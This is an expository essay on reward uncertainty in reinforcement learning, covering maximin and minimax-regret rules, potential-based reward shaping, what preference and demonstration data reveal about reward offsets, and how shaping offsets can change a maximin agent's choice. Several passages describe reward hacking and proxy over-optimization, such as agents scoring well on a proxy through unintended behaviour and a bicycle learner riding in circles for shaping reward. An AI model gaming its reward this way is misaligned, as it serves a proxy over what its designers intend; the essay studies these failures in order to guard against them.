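# How reward shaping changes worst-case choice between candidate reward functions

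## Background: candidate reward functions and worst-case rules

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each step an agent takes, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Two reward functions can rank the agent's options the same way in every situation and still give different totals. A cautious agent that is unsure which reward function is right may therefore behave differently depending on which of the two is among its candidates.

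### A robot that collects cans

Researchers usually write such problems as Markov decision processes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates them with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two *states*, high and low battery charge. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to return to base and recharge. Each action a leads to a *transition* from the current state s to a next state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For instance, a search that starts with a high charge may leave the charge high or reduce it to low. Each transition brings a reward R(s, a, s'). The robot gets one point for every can and minus three if its battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue it.

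A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is a complete plan of behaviour. The *start-state distribution* gives the probability of each state at the outset; suppose this robot always starts on a high charge. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, which keeps an endless sum finite. The *return* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

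J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ],

where the average runs over start states, transitions and the policy's own random choices. (Textbooks often use "return" for the sum on a single run and "expected return" for this average.) An *optimal policy* is one whose return no other policy exceeds.

Sutton and Barto leave most of the robot's numbers as symbols, so the values here are invented. A search finds four cans on average, a period of waiting brings one, and γ is 0.9. A search on a high charge leaves the charge high one time in three. One policy is to search whenever the charge is high and recharge whenever it is low. After each search, the charge is either still high or low enough to need one recharging step, which earns no reward. The return V from a high charge therefore satisfies V = 4 + 0.9 × (⅓V + ⅔ × 0.9V), which gives V = 25. Always waiting earns 1 + 0.9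 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If searching on a low charge ends in a rescue half the time, search-and-recharge is the optimal policy.

### Where several reward hypotheses come from

Now suppose nobody is sure what the office wants. Perhaps only the cans matter. Or perhaps the staff care less about cans, at 0.6 points each, and dislike the noise of a robot rummaging about, so that every search costs 2 points. Each of these is a *reward hypothesis*, a candidate reward function that may be the right one, and J_i(π) stands for the return of policy π under hypothesis i. (Sutton and Barto use the phrase for something else, the thesis that all goals amount to maximizing expected cumulative reward.)

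Careful designers end up in this position too. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give several reasons. People find it very hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, and a reward function needs a number for every state and action. People may also confuse how good a state is in itself with how good its consequences are.

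Even a reward function that works well is weak evidence of what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on test maps of grass and dirt, but the deployed robot then meets lava, which she never thought about. A penalty for driving over lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour on the test maps, so its absence does not show that she is indifferent to lava. The paper therefore treats the function she wrote, the *proxy*, as an observation about the intended reward, and many intended rewards are consistent with it.

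An agent can also learn a reward function from data, by watching an expert or by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same expert behaviour, and that the same goes for comparisons when two functions induce the same preferences. By their test, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use. Most of the data sources they study pass this test when the use is to compute an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. The same sources may not pass when the use is to compute a cautious policy from the whole set of candidates.

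Real experts are also imperfect, which widens the set of candidate reward functions. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), Huang, Wu and colleagues admit every reward function under which the expert's policy comes within a margin ε of the best achievable return. With several experts, a candidate must satisfy the constraint from each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalize this to almost any kind of feedback. Each piece of feedback restricts the candidates to a set, and the intersection of these sets is the *feasible set*, whose members are all equally plausible. The agent has to act without knowing which of them is correct.

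### Three rules for choosing

If the agent can attach a weight w_i to each hypothesis, with the weights adding up to one, it can maximize the expected return:

choose π to maximize Σ_i w_i J_i(π).

Because returns are sums of rewards, this is equivalent to averaging the reward functions with those weights and optimizing the average. With equal weights on the two office hypotheses, the robot would act as if it gained 0.8 points for a can and lost 1 point for a search.

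*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s, needs no weights. It scores a policy by its lowest return across the hypotheses and picks the policy whose score is highest:

choose π to maximize min_i J_i(π).

We can picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy, then an adversary sees it and picks the candidate reward function under which the policy does worst.

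*Minimax regret* does without weights too, but its adversary aims at something else. The *regret* of a policy under a hypothesis is the best return achievable under that hypothesis minus the return of the policy, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose π to minimize max_i [ max_π' J_i(π') − J_i(π) ],

where π' ranges over all policies. The rule goes back to Leonard Savage, who according to Regan and Boutilier suggested it without endorsing it. It comes with a guarantee in terms of missed opportunity. If the chosen policy has a largest regret of δ, then whichever hypothesis is right, no other policy would have earned more than δ extra.

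These rules can give different results, as they do for the office robot. Always waiting is optimal under the quiet-office hypothesis, and search-and-recharge is optimal under the cans-only hypothesis.

| Policy | Return, cans only | Return, quiet office | Mean return, equal weights | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and recharge | 25 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Always wait | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

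Maximin selects waiting, since no policy can return more than 6 under the quiet-office hypothesis and waiting returns more than that under the other. Between these two policies, minimax regret selects searching, which gives up at most 3.5 points, under the quiet-office hypothesis, whereas waiting gives up 15 under the cans-only hypothesis. (Choosing between the two at random before starting, with searching picked about four times in five, could reduce the largest regret to about 2.8.) Expected return also favours searching, unless the weight on the cans-only hypothesis is below about 0.19.

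### The appeal of the worst case

Most of the interest in worst-case rules for rewards comes from people who worry about agents pursuing a proxy too hard. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this goes wrong in small simulated environments. They paired a "true" reward function with proxies at various distances from it, optimized each proxy increasingly hard, and tracked the true return. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell.

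Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The points for all possible policies form a flat-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which its return increases. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior along the proxy's direction raises both returns. But the path eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, and the new direction can lower the true return while the proxy's return keeps rising.

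An agent may know only that the true reward's direction lies within some angle of the proxy's. It can then stop as soon as a further step might lower the return for one of the directions in that range. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for optimization paths with steadily diminishing gains, this stopping point has the highest worst-case return of any point on the path. In their experiments, stopping there always prevented the fall in true return.

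Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy itself by maximin. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy through behaviour its designers did not want. Their candidates are all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the proxy and the true reward may diverge without limit, and heavy optimization is liable to lead an agent there. Across five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained by an earlier method, which keeps the agent close to the reference policy while optimizing a single proxy.

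Planning with the mean reward function offers limited protection because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it discards the uncertainty they had inferred. If half the plausible reward functions penalize lava and the other half reward it by the same amount, the mean gives lava neither a reward nor a penalty, and the robot may drive straight in. Taking a mean also requires weights for the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli use a worst-case rule because the agent knows that the right reward function is in the feasible set but has no probability distribution over that set. For planning problems, they minimize worst-case regret.

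In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert takes the top route through a grid, which earns 100 under one candidate reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. A learner that must do at least as well as the expert under every candidate has to take the top route, because the bottom one earns 10 less under the first candidate. Maximin selects the bottom route, which guarantees 90 rather than 70. I find it hard to object to that choice, but minimax regret also selects the bottom route (a largest regret of 10 against 20), and so does expected return with equal weights on the candidates. The example is therefore a better argument against copying experts than for maximin.

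*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports the use of regret. It studies agents trained where a proxy goal and the intended goal call for similar behaviour, which then follow the proxy when the two conflict in deployment. The paper proves that this can happen when training approximately maximizes expected value, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard approach, although they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. The adversary in these methods picks environments, not reward functions, so the results support the general idea of minimizing worst-case regret more than the particular rule above.

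The same researchers report that caution can reduce reward. Early stopping, as used by Karwowski and colleagues, lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things because they might be lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative for similar reasons and prefer regret.

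### Comparing across hypotheses

To optimize the cans-only hypothesis, the robot compares 25 with 10, and to optimize the quiet-office hypothesis, it compares 2.5 with 6. Each comparison uses numbers from only one column of the table, so adding the same amount to both numbers doesn't change which is larger. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows this for the simplest case, a task that never ends. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the policies keep their order.

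Maximin also requires comparing scores along each row. Giving search-and-recharge a score of 2.5 means treating 2.5 points under the quiet-office hypothesis as worse than 25 points under the cans-only one. Minimax regret also compares across columns, but it compares losses, 3.5 points in one column against 15 in the other. Expected return adds the columns together, which requires deciding how much a point in one is worth in the other.

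Maximin compares rewards across candidate functions, and it is not clear what would justify that comparison. An expert's behaviour can show that waiting beats searching under some reward function, but not whether 6 points under that function is good or poor by the standards of another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their cautious planner. Its choices depended on where the zero of each feature lay, and those zeros were typically arbitrary. They concluded that rewards "are not absolute, they are relative", and a worst-case planner needs a reference point to measure them from.

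## Potential shaping and what it leaves unchanged

Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task doesn't change how the policies rank, and potential shaping generalizes this. The amount it adds varies between transitions, but the total over a whole run is the same whatever the agent does. If two reward functions rank all policies the same way but assign them different returns, they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, or both.

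### Bonuses that do not mislead

Engineers add extra rewards to help agents learn, since an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it. These extra rewards can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

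The 1999 paper, by Ng, Harada and Russell, removes the incentive to ride in circles. A *potential function* Φ assigns a number to each state, and *potential shaping* adds the discounted change in that number to the reward:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

If Φ is higher near the goal, riding towards it earns a bonus and riding away costs about as much. Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped and unshaped reward functions have the same optimal policies, whatever Φ is and whatever the transition probabilities are. (Porteus had a similar result in 1975, according to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025.)

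They also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless we assume more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the converse shows only that no other form is safe for all transition dynamics, so it does not rule out all other bonuses.

A short argument shows where the form comes from. Take an environment without chance, where each action leads to one known next state, and let the original reward be zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. Now add a bonus F and suppose that every policy is still optimal. All the actions available in a state s must then be equally good, so that

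F(s, a, s') + γV(s') = V(s),

where V(s) is the return from s under the bonus alone. Writing Φ for −V gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Any bonus of another form would therefore break some of the ties.

When an action's outcome is random, some other reward changes are also harmless. When the office robot searches on a high charge, the charge stays high one time in three. A bonus of 2 points when it stays high and a penalty of 1 point when it drops cancel out on average, so adding both to any reward function is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action and keeps the action's expected reward fixed. Whether the bonus and penalty cancel depends on the transition probabilities. With a better battery that stays high half the time, they would add half a point per search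 on average.

According to the course notes, Ng and colleagues proved their converse, that potential shaping is the only safe addition, for complete transition dynamics, where no transition is ruled out in advance. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make a weaker assumption in *Calculus on MDPs*. We may know that some transitions are impossible, as long as the remaining ones have "distinguishing actions", which means that if a state can lead to two different next states, a different action could lead to each. The agent can then control where it ends up in some environment consistent with that knowledge. Under this condition, only potential shaping preserves the optimal policies for every reward function and every consistent environment.

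### Why the additions cancel

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between appears twice with the same weight, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The sum *telescopes*, and only the two ends remain. If the run goes on forever, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and a finite set of states has a largest potential. What remains is −Φ(s₀). Averaging over runs gives

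J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The agent has no influence on where it starts, so E[Φ(s₀)] is the same for every policy. The constant −E[Φ(s₀)] is the *offset*.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent takes three steps, from a state with potential 4, through states with potentials 10 and 20, to an end state with potential 0.

| Step | Potentials | Reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Discount weight |
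|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 10 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 to 20 | 2 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 to 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 | 0.81 |

The original rewards total 1 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.9, and the shaped ones total 6 + 9 − 8.1 = 6.9. Shaping lowers the total by 4, the potential of the first state. A different route through states with potentials 0 and −10 would get shaping terms of −4, −9 and 10. Their discounted sum is −4 − 8.1 + 8.1 = −4, so that route's total would also fall by 4.

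The same thing happens when the path is random. Before shaping, the office robot earned 25 from search-and-recharge and 10 from always waiting under the cans-only hypothesis. With a potential of 20 on a high charge and 0 on a low one, the waiting robot loses 2 points at each step (0.9 × 20 − 20), so each step brings −1 instead of 1, and the return falls to −10. The return of search-and-recharge falls to 5. Both policies lose 20 points, so the gap between them stays at 15. However, that shared loss can change a maximin choice if another hypothesis has a different offset.

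The identity holds from every state, not just the start. Shaping lowers the value of each state s and of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. For example, if a policy's return is 1 point below the best before shaping, it is still 1 point below the best afterwards.

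Shaping does change learning speed, which is the reason for using it. Bahrpeyma describes Wiewiora's 2003 result for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. A learner that receives the shaping rewards and starts its table at zero makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts its table at Φ. A good potential therefore acts as a good first guess of the action values. So a candidate reward function may contain a potential that an engineer added only to speed up training, and that potential carries no information about what the engineer wanted.

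### When the cancellation fails

The derivation requires the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), to be zero or not to depend on the agent's actions. In tasks that end, the term may be nonzero and depend on those actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One action ends the run with no reward, in a state with potential 1,000. Another ends it with a reward of 100, in a state with potential 10. If the agent chooses between them from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the ending with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

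The problem arises because the run stops: if it had continued in its end state forever, the shaping would have subtracted (1 − γ)Φ(s_T) from the agent's reward at every further step, and these subtractions would have added up to exactly what the agent gained on arrival. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the shaping reward on the last transition, but that only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials.

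When the potential is set to zero at the end of a run, shaping can reward a bad final step. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava, using minus the distance to the goal as the potential. The potential is negative until the run ends, so a step into the lava, which ends the run at potential zero, earns a bonus. Next to the lava, this bonus can exceed the one for a step towards the goal. Over a whole run, the shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so stepping into the lava is never the best choice. But the agents learned from individual steps, and a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

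The same rule explains why a flat bonus is harmless in some tasks and not in others. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential has to return to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar consider a potential of k everywhere except at the end, where the agent loses k(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and k on the last one. With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and three steps, the discounted losses add up to 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10, and a longer run would also lose 10. Without the adjustment on the last step, a flat bonus adds more reward to longer runs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that repeated bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task.

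Cutting a run off after a fixed number of steps also leaves a shaping term that depends on the final state. Suppose the office robot stops after three steps, and a high charge still has a potential of 20. Without shaping, search-and-recharge earns 7.72 over the three steps and waiting earns 2.71. With shaping, both lose 20 at the start, and a robot that finishes on a high charge gets back 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58. The waiting robot always finishes on a high charge, while the searching robot does so about 48% of the time and gets back 7.02 on average. The shaped returns are therefore −5.26 for searching and −2.71 for waiting, so waiting now ranks higher.

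A long horizon makes the remainder small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, which multiplies the last potential by about 0.04, so the gap between two policies can change by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating the cut-off as an ending and setting the potential to zero there, which removes the remainder entirely. The state where one run is cut off may keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. The course notes do this with a separate potential for each time step and a correction at the last one.

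Finally, the γ in the shaping term must be the one that discounts the rewards. Suppose an engineer shapes with γ but the agent discounts its rewards by δ. Over an endless run, the shaping terms then add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ) × [Φ(s₁) + δΦ(s₂) + δ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The second part depends on which states the agent visits, so it differs between policies. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar consider an undiscounted sum of rewards. An agent that stays at its starting distance until the time limit collects about 3.24 points of extra shaping reward, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1. This also matters for learned rewards, because the discount factor attributed to an expert may be a guess. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, include a wrong discount factor among the errors they study, and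 conclude that even very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

### Four kinds of behavioural equivalence

People who call two reward functions "behaviourally equivalent" may mean any of four things. The strictest meaning is that every policy has the same return under both. A looser one is that both produce the same *softmax* behaviour. A softmax agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. It therefore makes mistakes, but makes fewer of those that lose more return. A still looser meaning is that both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The loosest is that both have the same optimal policies, even if they rank the other policies differently.

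Besides potential shaping and S'-redistribution, two other changes to a reward function matter here. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An *optimality-preserving transformation*, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, starts from any function Ψ of the state, which will serve as the new optimal value. The new rewards R' must then satisfy

E[R'(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s),

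where S' is the random next state, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. An inferior action may fall short by any amount, so the order of inferior policies can change.

The table shows what each change to the reward preserves. The entries for softmax behaviour and optimal policies come from Skalse and colleagues, and those for returns and rankings come from Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Both groups assume finitely many states and actions, and Skalse and Abate also assume that every state is reachable.

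| Change to the reward function | Same returns | Same softmax behaviour | Same ranking | Same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S'-redistribution | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Potential shaping with E[Φ(s₀)] = 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other potential shaping | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive scaling | no | no | yes | yes |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | no | no | no | yes |

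Positive scaling changes softmax behaviour because it changes the size of the gaps between action values. If all rewards double and β stays the same, a softmax agent makes fewer mistakes, while an optimal agent's behaviour doesn't change.

These lists are complete. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, in any combination. Their proof uses the picture of policies as points from the discussion of Goodhart's law. A policy's return is a linear function of its point, and the points fill an open region of the flat space that contains them. If two linear functions put all the points of such a region in the same order, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

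J₂(π) = c J₁(π) + b.

Scaling determines c and shaping determines b. When two reward functions differ only by shaping, c is 1 and b is the offset. The value of b does not affect how either function ranks policies.

S'-redistribution preserves everything in the table, but only in the environment for which we worked it out. Skalse and colleagues show that if a learner can identify the reward only up to S'-redistribution, the reward function it learns can be almost arbitrary for any action whose transition probabilities change in deployment. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies and rankings in any environment with the same discount factor, though its offset can change if the start states do.

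### Potentials at the start

The office robot's potential function assigns a number to each of its two charge levels. The robot always starts on a high charge, so only the potential of that state affects its return. If the potential is 0 on a high charge and 20 on a low one, the robot gains 18 points when its charge drops. It loses 20 when it recharges one step later, which is 18 after discounting. The gain and loss cancel, and every policy keeps its original return.

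Potential shaping often changes the reward at individual steps a great deal, but it affects J(π) only through the average potential at the start, E[Φ(s₀)]. A potential function for n states has n free values, so requiring E[Φ(s₀)] = 0 leaves n − 1 independent ways to shape a reward function without changing its returns.

Skalse and colleagues call a potential function *k-initial* if it equals k at every state where a run can start. Shaping with such a function lowers the total of every run by exactly k. It therefore lowers the return of every policy by k as well, which leaves returns unchanged when k is 0. They also prove that if two reward functions give totals that differ by k on every possible run, the functions differ by k-initial shaping, except perhaps on transitions that no run can reach. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement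 Learning*, add that shaping and positive scaling of the reward together correspond exactly to multiplying a run's total by a positive number and adding a constant.

Being 0-initial is a stronger condition than having an average start potential of zero. Suppose a robot starts half its days in the kitchen, where the potential is 5, and half in the lobby, where it is −5. The average is zero, so no policy's expected return changes. But every run from the kitchen scores 5 points less and every run from the lobby scores 5 points more, which may change how a kitchen run ranks against a lobby run.

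A potential that doesn't affect returns for one set of start states can also affect them for another. The office robot's potential of 20 on a low charge has no effect when the robot starts on a high charge, but it lowers every policy's return by 20 points when the robot starts on a low one.

### What data can reveal about the offset

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions each of several kinds of data would leave possible, given unlimited observations in a known environment. Their results help determine whether a learner could find out the offset.

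| Data | What remains undetermined | Settles the offset? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | optimality-preserving transformations | no |
| Demonstrations by a softmax expert | all potential shaping, S'-redistribution | no |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | k-initial shaping, for any k | no |
| Preferences between gambles over whole runs | k-initial shaping, positive scaling | no |
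| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | nothing | yes |
| Returns of whole runs, as numbers | 0-initial shaping | yes |

(The table leaves out rewards for transitions that cannot occur or that no run can reach, which no data of these kinds could settle. It also assumes that the optimal expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions and that we see what the experts would do in every state.)

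Demonstrations can't reveal shaping because an expert, even one who makes mistakes, responds to differences in value between actions, which shaping doesn't change. Comparisons of whole runs can't fully reveal it either, for a similar reason. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers one run to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. K-initial shaping lowers both totals by k, so the difference stays the same. Comparisons still narrow down the potential more than demonstrations do, because they show how runs from different start states compare. If people only compare runs that begin in the same state, each start state has its own undetermined constant. The same is true of each prompt when people compare a language model's answers to it.

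Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources always narrows the possible reward functions further than either source alone when each settles something the other leaves open. But demonstrations and comparisons of whole runs both leave k-initial shaping open for every k, so combining them cannot reveal the offset.

Fragments are different because they can have different lengths. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between any two fragments of a run, including a single transition and an empty fragment, which has a total reward of zero. A person comparing these two judges whether the transition is better than nothing, and how often they choose it shows by how much. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show which rewards were above zero but not how large they were.

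This result depends on the strong assumptions that the learner knows exactly how people's errors depend on the gap between totals, and that people can judge a moment of behaviour against no behaviour at all. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. If all fragments have the same length n, however, a constant potential of k lowers each total by k(1 − γ^n), which cancels in every comparison. In a task that never ends, a constant potential just adds a constant to every reward, so the learner cannot determine that constant by comparing fragments of equal length.

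A learner that sees the numerical return of every possible run can rule out shaping with a nonzero k, because such shaping would change the returns. Only 0-initial shaping remains, which has no effect on returns. Reports of action values would also rule out a nonzero k, since shaping lowers them by Φ(s). The result assumes that the numbers are the true returns, so whoever supplies them must already have decided what a return of zero means.

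## How potentials change the maximin choice

In the office robot example, maximin without shaping selects waiting, whose lowest return is 6. If only the cans-only hypothesis includes the potential of 20 on a high charge, its returns are 5 for search-and-recharge and −10 for waiting. The lowest return of search-and-recharge is still 2.5, but that of waiting is now −10, so maximin selects search-and-recharge. The ranking of the two policies under each hypothesis is unchanged.

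An engineer can cause the same switch without meaning to shape anything. Suppose she scores the robot on the number of cans it collects minus a norm of two per step. With γ = 0.9, the norm amounts to 20 cans over an endless run. A can is worth 1 point under the cans-only hypothesis and 0.6 under the quiet-office one, so the returns fall by 20 and 12. Searching now returns 5 and −9.5, and waiting returns −10 and −6, so maximin selects searching because its worst case is half a point better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features in the training environment does not change what their method infers about the weights on those features. The norm therefore leaves the evidence unchanged, but it lowers returns by different amounts under hypotheses with different weights.

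### Three routes through a grid

The grid example from Huang and colleagues can show how large an offset has to be to change the maximin choice. The expert's top route, E, returns 100 under hypothesis 1 and 70 under hypothesis 2, and the bottom route, A, returns 90 under both. A third policy, B, which is added here and is not in their paper, returns 60 under hypothesis 1 and 95 under hypothesis 2. In this example, their test for candidates lets the expert fall up to 25 points short of the best policy. E is exactly 25 points behind B under hypothesis 2, so both hypotheses still pass.

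Shaping hypothesis 2 with a potential of −c at the start and zero in every other state adds c, which may be negative, to every return under that hypothesis, because the agent gets c extra points for leaving the start and every route leaves it. Whatever c is, hypothesis 1 ranks E above A and A above B, and hypothesis 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Hypothesis 2 also passes the 25-point test for any c, because the test compares two returns under the same hypothesis.

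| Policy | Return, hypothesis 1 | Return, hypothesis 2 | Lowest return, c = 0 | Lowest return, c = 25 | Lowest return, c = −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 30 |
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 95 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

When c is positive, A's lowest return stays at 90, and E's is higher once 70 + c exceeds 90. When c is negative, A's lowest return is 90 + c, and B's is higher once 90 + c drops below 60. An agent that must choose one of the three therefore picks B when c is below −30, A when c is between −30 and 20, and E when c is above 20.

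Modest changes to the per-step reward can produce these offsets. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, a return of 100 corresponds to one point per step. Adding a quarter of a point to every reward under hypothesis 2 gives c = 25, which is enough to change the maximin choice from A to E.

Huang and colleagues mention another test, which accepts a reward function only if the expert achieves a certain fraction of the best return (assuming that returns are positive). This test does depend on the offset. Suppose the fraction is 70%. Without shaping, E achieves 70 out of 95 under hypothesis 2, or about 74%, and passes. With c = −12, it achieves 58 out of 83, just under 70%, so hypothesis 2 is rejected. Maximin then considers only hypothesis 1 and selects E. Under the 25-point test, lowering hypothesis 2 moves the choice towards B, so the same potential can shift the choice in opposite directions depending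 on which test the agent uses.

### Agents that can randomize

At c = 20, E and A each guarantee 90. An agent that picks E two-thirds of the time and A otherwise averages about 96.7 under both hypotheses, more than either choice guarantees alone. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when policies may be random, the achievable combinations of returns form a convex polytope, so every mixture of achievable returns is also achievable. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for randomizing whenever a concave function scores the returns, and the minimum is concave. The exact algorithm of Huang and colleagues also produces a random mixture of policies.

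In this example, the best mixture makes the two returns equal. If the agent picks E with probability x and A otherwise, that requires

90 + 10x = 90 − 20x + c, so x = c/30.

If it mixes A with B instead, picking B with probability y, it requires

90 − 30y = 90 + 5y + c, so y = −c/35.

The choice therefore shifts from A to E as c rises from 0 to 30, and from A to B as c falls from 0 to −35.

| c | Maximin choice | Return, hypothesis 1 | Return, hypothesis 2, before shaping | Lowest return after shaping |
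|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | B | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| −14 | A 60%, B 40% | 78 | 92 | 78 |
| 0 | A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | A 50%, E 50% | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| 30 | E | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Randomizing makes the agent more sensitive to small offsets and less sensitive to large ones. An agent that doesn't randomize keeps to A over a range of 50 points and then switches completely. If it can randomize, any nonzero c changes its choice, but an offset of 3 makes it take the expert's route only one time in ten. Over the whole range in the table, one hypothesis's gain plus the other's loss equals the change in c. When c goes from 0 to 30, for instance, hypothesis 1 gains 10 points and hypothesis 2 loses 20.

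An agent that maximizes expected return would ignore c, because c adds the same amount to every policy's score. To move that agent from A to E, we would have to change its weights. E and A tie at 90 when hypothesis 1 has a weight of 2/3, and A and B tie at 90 when it has a weight of 1/7. So when c is between 0 and 30, a maximin agent makes a choice that would be optimal for an expected-return agent with a weight of 2/3 on hypothesis 1. When c is between −35 and 0, the weight that would justify its choice is 1/7. Above 30, any weight of 2/3 or more would justify its choice, and below −35, any weight of 1/7 or less would. Raising a hypothesis's offset thus affects a maximin agent much as lowering that hypothesis's probability affects an expected-return agent, although a potential is no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

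### Which policies an offset can select

The right offset can make maximin select any of E, A and B. More generally, offsets can make any *weakly Pareto-efficient* policy a maximin choice. A policy is weakly Pareto-efficient if no other policy does strictly better under every hypothesis. For any such policy π*, adding the offset −J_i(π*) to each hypothesis i, for example with a potential of J_i(π*) at every start state, makes the return of π* exactly zero under every hypothesis. Any other policy does no better than π* under at least one hypothesis, so its lowest return is zero or less. Therefore π* is a maximin choice.

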